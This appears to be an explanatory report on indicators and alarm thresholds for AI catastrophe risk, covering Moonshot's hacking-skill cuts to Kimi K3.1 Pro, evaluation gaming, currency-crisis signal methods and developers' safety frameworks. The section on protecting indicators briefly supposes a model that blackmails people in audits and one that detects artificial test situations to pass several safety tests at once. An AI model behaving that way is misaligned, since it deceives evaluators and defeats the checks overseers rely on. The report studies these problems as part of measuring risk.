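The Chinese company Moonshot noticed that its model Kimi K3.1 Pro was getting better at hacking as training continued, and tried to reduce this dangerous ability before letting anyone download the model. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in a later stage of training. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

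Moonshot measured the effect of cutting its model's hacking skills with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3.

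Moonshot's comparison is good evidence that the cuts lowered the score, because it tested the model with and without them. There is no sign that Moonshot chose the cuts to suit this test. But the effect on actual attacks depends on what attackers need to do. If attempts are independent, the 9.5-point drop lowers the success rate from 99.9 to 99.3 percent for an attacker who needs any one of three flaws to work, and from 61 to 35 percent for an attacker who needs five steps in a row to work.

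Attackers can also respond to the cuts. They can download the model and train it further on the kind of material Moonshot removed, and Moonshot's score doesn't measure how much time or money this would take. Or they can switch to another model. A rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent on Moonshot's test, so an attacker who switched would lose only about half as much ability as Moonshot's score suggests. The Lucas critique applies here because the harm depends on how people react to the policy as well as on the model.

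Maier calls the reduction modest and notes that outsiders can't check the comparison, but they can now test the released model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that Kimi did about as well as a leading closed model from June on three simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore still very good at hacking, but the institute would also have needed the version without the cuts to measure what they achieved.

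A more useful test would give a skilled team the released model, a fixed budget and permission to retrain it, then measure how well the team could use it to attack realistic targets. If the team quickly got the score back to 90 percent, the cuts would have added very little safety, but if it failed after months of work, the 9.5 points would greatly understate how much they added.

### Protecting an indicator, and what it costs

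Held-out tests are the simplest protection. The developer trains on some cases and sets others aside for testing, preferably of a different kind, as Anthropic did with its audits. This guards against both contamination and deliberate preparation. But outsiders can't check a secret test for mistakes, and the developer can't make full use of the results. If a held-out test shows that a model blackmails people, the developer will want to fix the problem, but once it uses the test to guide the fix, the test is no longer held out.

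A held-out test also becomes less reliable if developers use it to choose between models. Suppose a company tries 20 equally good training methods and picks the one with the best audit score. By luck alone, the winner will on average score almost two standard errors better than its true level. The company can avoid this by testing the winner again on new cases, but must then pay for a second audit.

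Using several different kinds of measures makes it harder to improve the scores without improving the model. If a dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of passing each of three tests, and the tests fail for unrelated reasons, it will pass all three only 0.8 percent of the time. If the tests can all fail for the same reason, for instance because the model detects artificial situations, the chance could be as high as 20 percent. Adding a different kind of evidence, such as records of real use, is therefore more useful than adding another test of the same kind. But different measures take more work to maintain and often disagree, so a company can emphasise whichever looks best.

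Rotation means regularly replacing the tasks so that preparing for last year's test doesn't help much with this year's. This makes the trend less reliable, because the new tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones. METR's estimated trend shifted in this way when it enlarged its suite. Testers can reduce this problem by running the same models on the old and new tasks, or by keeping some tasks for several years, though developers then have the most time to prepare for the tasks that are kept.

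Some measures are hard to fake because the easiest way to do well on them is to have the property they are meant to measure. For example, a drug company can't easily fake a lower death rate in a trial run by someone else. For AI, the closest equivalents are probably long attacks by independent experts, randomised trials of what people can do with a model's help, and audited records of harm in normal use.

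These measures are also slow and expensive for people who use them honestly, so they produce few results. If a team of experts can afford only 20 attempts to make a model do something dangerous and all 20 fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent. Cheap tests can provide thousands of results, and a company is likely to rely on them from week to week. It could check whether improvements on the cheap tests were real by running the expensive test on a random sample of its models, without announcing which ones. The gaps between checks would still be long, so a model could be in use for months before anyone discovered that its good scores meant little.

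## Setting alarm levels and combining indicators

A company that trusts its indicator still has to decide what reading should make it act. The best level depends on how rare the outcome is and how much harm false alarms and missed warnings would do. If the company watches several indicators, it also has to work out how much more it learns when two of them reach their alarm levels together than when only one does, which may be very little.

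### Why most alarms about rare events are false

An indicator with the barometer's error rates gives warning of 80 percent of outcomes and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of cases where the outcome doesn't happen. If the outcome has a 2 percent chance of happening, 20 of 1,000 cases end in it and 980 don't. The alarm goes off in 16 of the 20 and in 98 of the 980, so only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14 percent, are true.

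The result depends heavily on how likely the outcome was to begin with:

| Chance of the outcome beforehand | Chance after an alarm | Chance after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 30% | 77% | 9% |

People can therefore agree about how accurate an indicator is and still disagree about what to do when it goes off. If the superforecasters and experts in the conditional trees study accepted these error rates, one alarm would raise the superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk from 0.25 to 2 percent and the experts' from 17 to 62 percent.

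When an outcome is rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are correct far more than catching the last few cases does. If the indicator in the 2 percent example caught every outcome, that share would rise only from 14 to 17 percent. Cutting its false-alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent instead would raise the share to 62 percent.

### When a doubtful alarm is worth acting on

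Suppose a precaution costs C each time someone takes it, and saves B on average if the outcome was on its way. B is the size of the loss multiplied by the chance that the precaution prevents it. If p is the probability of the outcome given the current reading, the precaution is worth taking when

p > C/B.

An alarm that is true 14 percent of the time therefore justifies any precaution whose benefit, if the danger is real, is more than about seven times its cost. If that benefit is more than about 220 times the cost, the precaution is worth taking even without an alarm. The indicator affects the decision only when the ratio of benefit to cost is between those two values.

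The same reasoning shows where to set the alarm. This invented indicator has three possible levels, again with 20 outcomes in 1,000 cases. The last three columns give the total saving minus the total cost, in units of C:

| Alarm level | True alarms | False alarms | If B = 5C | If B = 20C | If B = 100C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 294 | −218 | 67 | 1,587 |
| Medium | 16 | 98 | −34 | 206 | 1,486 |
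| High | 10 | 20 | 20 | 170 | 970 |

The best alarm level depends on the ratio of B, the benefit of a true alarm, to C, the cost of each alarm, true or false. Lowering the level is worthwhile as long as the extra true alarms save more than all the extra alarms cost. Going from high to medium adds six true alarms and 78 false ones, so it is worthwhile if B is more than 14 times C. Going from medium to low adds three true alarms and 196 false ones, so B has to be more than 66 times C.

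On a continuous scale where higher readings are always stronger evidence, the best alarm level is the reading at which

LR = ((1 − P(U)) / P(U)) × (C / (B − C)),

where LR is the likelihood ratio of that exact reading. With a 2 percent risk and B equal to 20C, this comes to 49/19, or about 2.6.

AI companies have begun to disclose the drawbacks of their precautions. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. False alarms can also disrupt customers' work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its GPT-6 Astra model may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and stop a task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity.

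B depends on how well the precaution works as well as on the size of the loss, so an alarm may not justify a precaution even if the loss is human extinction. For example, a pause by one company may hardly reduce a risk that comes from all of them. Some precautions also create risks. Withholding a model that finds software flaws, for instance, also withholds it from the people who would fix them. Frequent false alarms can also make staff careless. If the precaution then works half as often, B is halved, and the best alarm level goes up.

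### The signals approach to currency crises

Economists have tested this kind of warning system on real currency crises, in which a country's currency suddenly loses much of its value or its central bank spends much of its foreign reserves defending it. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed watching a set of monthly indicators, each with its own threshold. An indicator that crosses its threshold signals a crisis within the next 24 months.

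*Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999) describes the method in detail. Each threshold is a percentile of a country's own history. For example, if the threshold for credit growth is the 80th percentile, the indicator signals in any month when a country's credit growth is in the top 20 percent of its recorded values. The percentile is the same for every country, but the corresponding growth rate varies.

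The method picks the percentile with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = false-alarm rate / sensitivity.

This ratio is the inverse of the likelihood ratio. When Berg and Pattillo recalculated it for 15 indicators using data up to April 1995, the best result was 0.25, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 4, for a currency that was overvalued compared with its long-run trend. Seven of the 15 indicators, including falling share prices at 1.59, had ratios above 1, meaning they gave signals more often in calm periods than before crises.

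Minimising this ratio ignores both the loss from a precaution and the loss from a missed crisis. In the invented table of alarm levels, the ratio is 0.32 for the low level, 0.13 for the medium and 0.04 for the high, so the method would always select the high level, even when a missed outcome causes 100 times as much loss as a precaution.

Kaminsky later combined the indicators into one estimated probability of crisis, giving more weight to those with lower noise-to-signal ratios. Berg and Pattillo asked how useful this would have been to someone trying to predict the Asian crisis of 1997. They checked 460 monthly forecasts for individual countries, 122 of which came within 24 months before a crisis:

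| Alarm when the estimated probability exceeds | True alarms | False alarms | Pre-crisis months missed | Share of alarms that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 31 | 52 | 91 | 37% |
| 50% | 5 | 1 | 117 | 83% |

At the 25 percent level, the system missed three-quarters of the pre-crisis months, and 63 percent of its alarms were false. It still did better than guessing, because a crisis followed 37 percent of the months with an alarm and only 24 percent of those without one. At the 50 percent level, a crisis followed nearly every alarm, but the system caught just 4 percent of the pre-crisis months. The noise-to-signal ratio is about eight times better at the higher level, but a government relying on that level would have had almost no warning.

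The difference between 37 and 24 percent was statistically significant, but the test probably overstates the evidence because, as with recession months, the 122 pre-crisis months came from far fewer crises.

The system also ranked countries by how severe their crises would be, and its estimates accounted for 28 percent of the variation in the actual ranking. Two other models accounted for 11 percent and at most 5 percent, and neither result was statistically significant. But the system's estimate for Thailand, where the crisis began, stayed below 17 percent throughout 1996, while its estimate for Brazil, which had no crisis in 1997, stayed above 30 percent.

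In *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, Edison built on the same approach and found that it anticipated some of the 1997 and 1998 crises fairly well. A later review, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, lists the weaknesses she found, including many false alarms and an inability to predict exactly when a crisis would come.

Anyone setting these thresholds in April 1997 could use data only up to April 1995, because nobody yet knew whether a crisis would follow later months within the two-year window. For AI catastrophe, the window runs to 2100, so there are no usable months.

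### Indicators that share a cause

Another problem with Kaminsky's combined measure is that it partly counts the same event twice. Two of its best indicators were a fall in foreign reserves and a rise in the ratio of the money supply to those reserves, and both tend to give a signal when a central bank loses reserves.

AI benchmarks have the same problem. Suppose two hacking benchmarks each have the error rates from the earlier example, and so a likelihood ratio of 8, and the chance of a large cyberattack is 2 percent before either goes off. If both go off, their ratios can be multiplied only if their errors are independent. Multiplying them would give 64 and raise the chance of an attack to 57 percent.

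That would be correct only if the benchmarks made their mistakes independently. In practice both scores rise when a company releases a generally better model, so they are usually wrong at the same time. In 10,000 imagined cases, the results might be:

| Benchmarks giving an alarm | Attack follows | No attack | Share followed by an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 152 | 784 | 16% |
| Only one | 16 | 392 | 4% |
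| Neither | 32 | 8,624 | 0.4% |

With both alarms, the chance of an attack is 16 percent, hardly more than the 14 percent for a single benchmark. The correct formula for two alarms, a and b, is

LR(a and b) = LR(a) × P(b|a, U) / P(b|a, not U).

The last fraction measures how much evidence the second alarm adds once the first is known. Here it is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, so the combined likelihood ratio is 9.5 instead of 64.

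Two good indicators of the same danger will both rise when that danger rises, and their agreement is then real evidence, so correlation alone doesn't prove double counting. The problem arises when they also go off together in cases where no attack follows. These benchmarks do so in 784 of 9,800 such cases, compared with only 98 if they were independent.

Dependence also limits the gain from combining indicators with "and" or "or". McCaslin and colleagues recommend "and" for several weak signals that go off too easily, and "or" when a strong signal misses too many relevant cases. If the two benchmarks were independent, requiring both to go off would cut the false-alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent, but in this example it would cut the rate only to 8 percent.

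### Asking about every combination

Without past cases, someone has to judge how the indicators overlap. McCaslin and colleagues tried this with four of the questions that superforecasters had found most informative. The two 2030 questions were about AI shutting people out of money, voting or travel, and about extinction-level pathogens. The two 2050 questions were about shutting down a power-seeking AI, and about AI accidentally killing more than a million people without an effective response.

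Four yes-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers. Seven superforecasters gave each combination a probability, with the 16 adding up to 100 percent, and then estimated the risk of extinction in each. The form showed them the overall extinction risk their answers implied, so they could revise their answers if it looked wrong.

On average, they would multiply their estimate of the risk by 10.7 if all four events happened and by 0.3 if none did. They gave a 2.82 percent chance that both the pathogen and the mass-death questions would resolve yes. If both did, their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.94 to 6.21 percent.

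The same forecasters had earlier rated the questions one at a time, and their average relative risks were 13.4, 1.9, 2.4 and 23.2. Multiplying these gives about 1,400, which would raise their starting risk of 0.25 percent to more than 100 percent, so multiplication can badly overstate the combined risk. The gap between 1,400 and 10.7 doesn't measure how much the questions overlap, though, because much of it comes from a few extreme answers and a different way of averaging.

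The combinations survey also has an averaging flaw. The team averaged the probability of each combination and the extinction risk if it occurred separately. Suppose one person gives a combination a 1 percent chance and a 50 percent extinction risk, while another gives it a 50 percent chance and a 0.1 percent risk. Their estimates of the chance that the combination occurs and extinction follows are 0.5 and 0.05 percent, but multiplying their averages gives 6.4 percent. This may have affected the results, since the changes individual forecasters reported would bring their average extinction risk to at most about 0.8 percent, not 0.94 percent.

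The survey also requires many estimates from each respondent. A full set of answers for n indicators contains 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 independent numbers, which is 31 for four indicators and 2,047 for ten. If the indicators were independent once the outcome is known, nine numbers would be enough for four indicators and 21 for ten. A practical compromise is to ask about combinations only for indicators that probably share a cause.

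### The thresholds that developers and governments use

The largest AI developers publish thresholds at which they promise stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two main levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "High" capability as enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" as enough to open unprecedented new ones. Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards in place during development.

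A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. The company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the threshold, the first model to do so.

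Acting on "cannot rule out" means setting a low alarm level. This will produce more false alarms than waiting for proof, but a pause of a few weeks does much less harm than the theft of a model that can attack well-protected systems. In this case, further tests supported the alarm.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, so that two years of normal progress happen in one, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If normal progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power each year, doubled progress is equivalent to an 81-fold increase in one year.

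The doubling test is less exact than it sounds, because it depends on how people measure progress and what they think caused it. For example, METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow rose by about a quarter just because METR changed its tasks.

Anthropic's other thresholds are even harder to measure. One is whether a model can significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as a science undergraduate, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet say in much detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's 2025 version, similarly notes that the framework leaves out the details of its capability tests.

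The published reasons for these thresholds are mostly descriptions of how harm could happen, not backtests. Only one model has reached the Critical level, so nobody could calculate a hit rate for it. The lack of backtests matters less than it would for a forecast, because the thresholds are meant to trigger precautions, which can be worthwhile even if no catastrophe would have followed. But without error rates, outsiders can't tell whether a company has set its level too high.

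Thresholds that rely on judgement also become harder to apply as models get closer to them. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its then-current AI research threshold, but said ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. The cost rule supports this, since a report takes little enough work that a developer can write one without waiting for an alarm.

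GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes developers' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The EU law, as adopted in 2024, also sets a purely numerical threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Regulators can check how much computing power was used to train a model far more easily than they can check its ability to help make a weapon, but computing power doesn't measure what the model can do. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model trained two years later needs only a ninth of the computing power to reach the same ability. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

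Companies may soon have shared thresholds as well. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI can surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. According to a commentary of the same name by Downes (2026), the proposed yardstick is perplexity, normally a measure of how well a model predicts text. Downes thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits. Perplexity can be measured precisely, but somebody would still have to show that a given value corresponds to a given level of danger.

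### A validation record

Anyone who uses an indicator can write down in advance what it is supposed to predict, how good the evidence is and what would make them drop it. This example is for a hacking benchmark, with an invented alarm level and invented percentages:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Best score by any publicly available AI model on a fixed, private set of hacking tasks |
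| Target | A cyberattack that costs a financial firm at least $100 million within six months, as judged by an independent panel |
| Claimed link | Correlation only: a large attack follows 40% of alarms and 20% of six-month periods without one. No claim about extinction |
| Evidence that the score reflects hacking ability | Fair: Kimi K3.1 Pro did well on both Moonshot's test and the UK institute's simulated networks |
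| Evidence that the ability works on real targets | Limited: AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but one case doesn't give a success rate |
| Evidence that it leads to large losses | None yet: nobody counts failed attacks, and defenders use the same models |
| Known biases | Contamination; higher scores from better tools; losses that firms report late or never; both series rising over time |
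| Threshold | A rise of 15 points in six months, with at most one alarm per six months. Suitable for precautions that cost 20–40% of what they would save if an attack were coming |
| Retire it if | Two or fewer of the first ten alarms precede a large attack, or leading models all score above 95% |

The rule for retiring an indicator can err in either direction. If the claim in the record is true, there is still about a 17 percent chance that two or fewer of the first ten alarms will precede an attack, and the user will drop a good indicator. If alarms are worthless and an attack follows only 20 percent of them, there is about a 32 percent chance that the user will keep the indicator.

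Collecting ten alarms would also take at least five years, and leading models could easily reach 95 percent before then. The user could get an answer sooner by counting attacks that cost $10 million or more, which are more common, or by including other industries. Either change would need a new estimate of how often attacks happen without an alarm, and the lower dollar threshold would make the target even less like a catastrophe.
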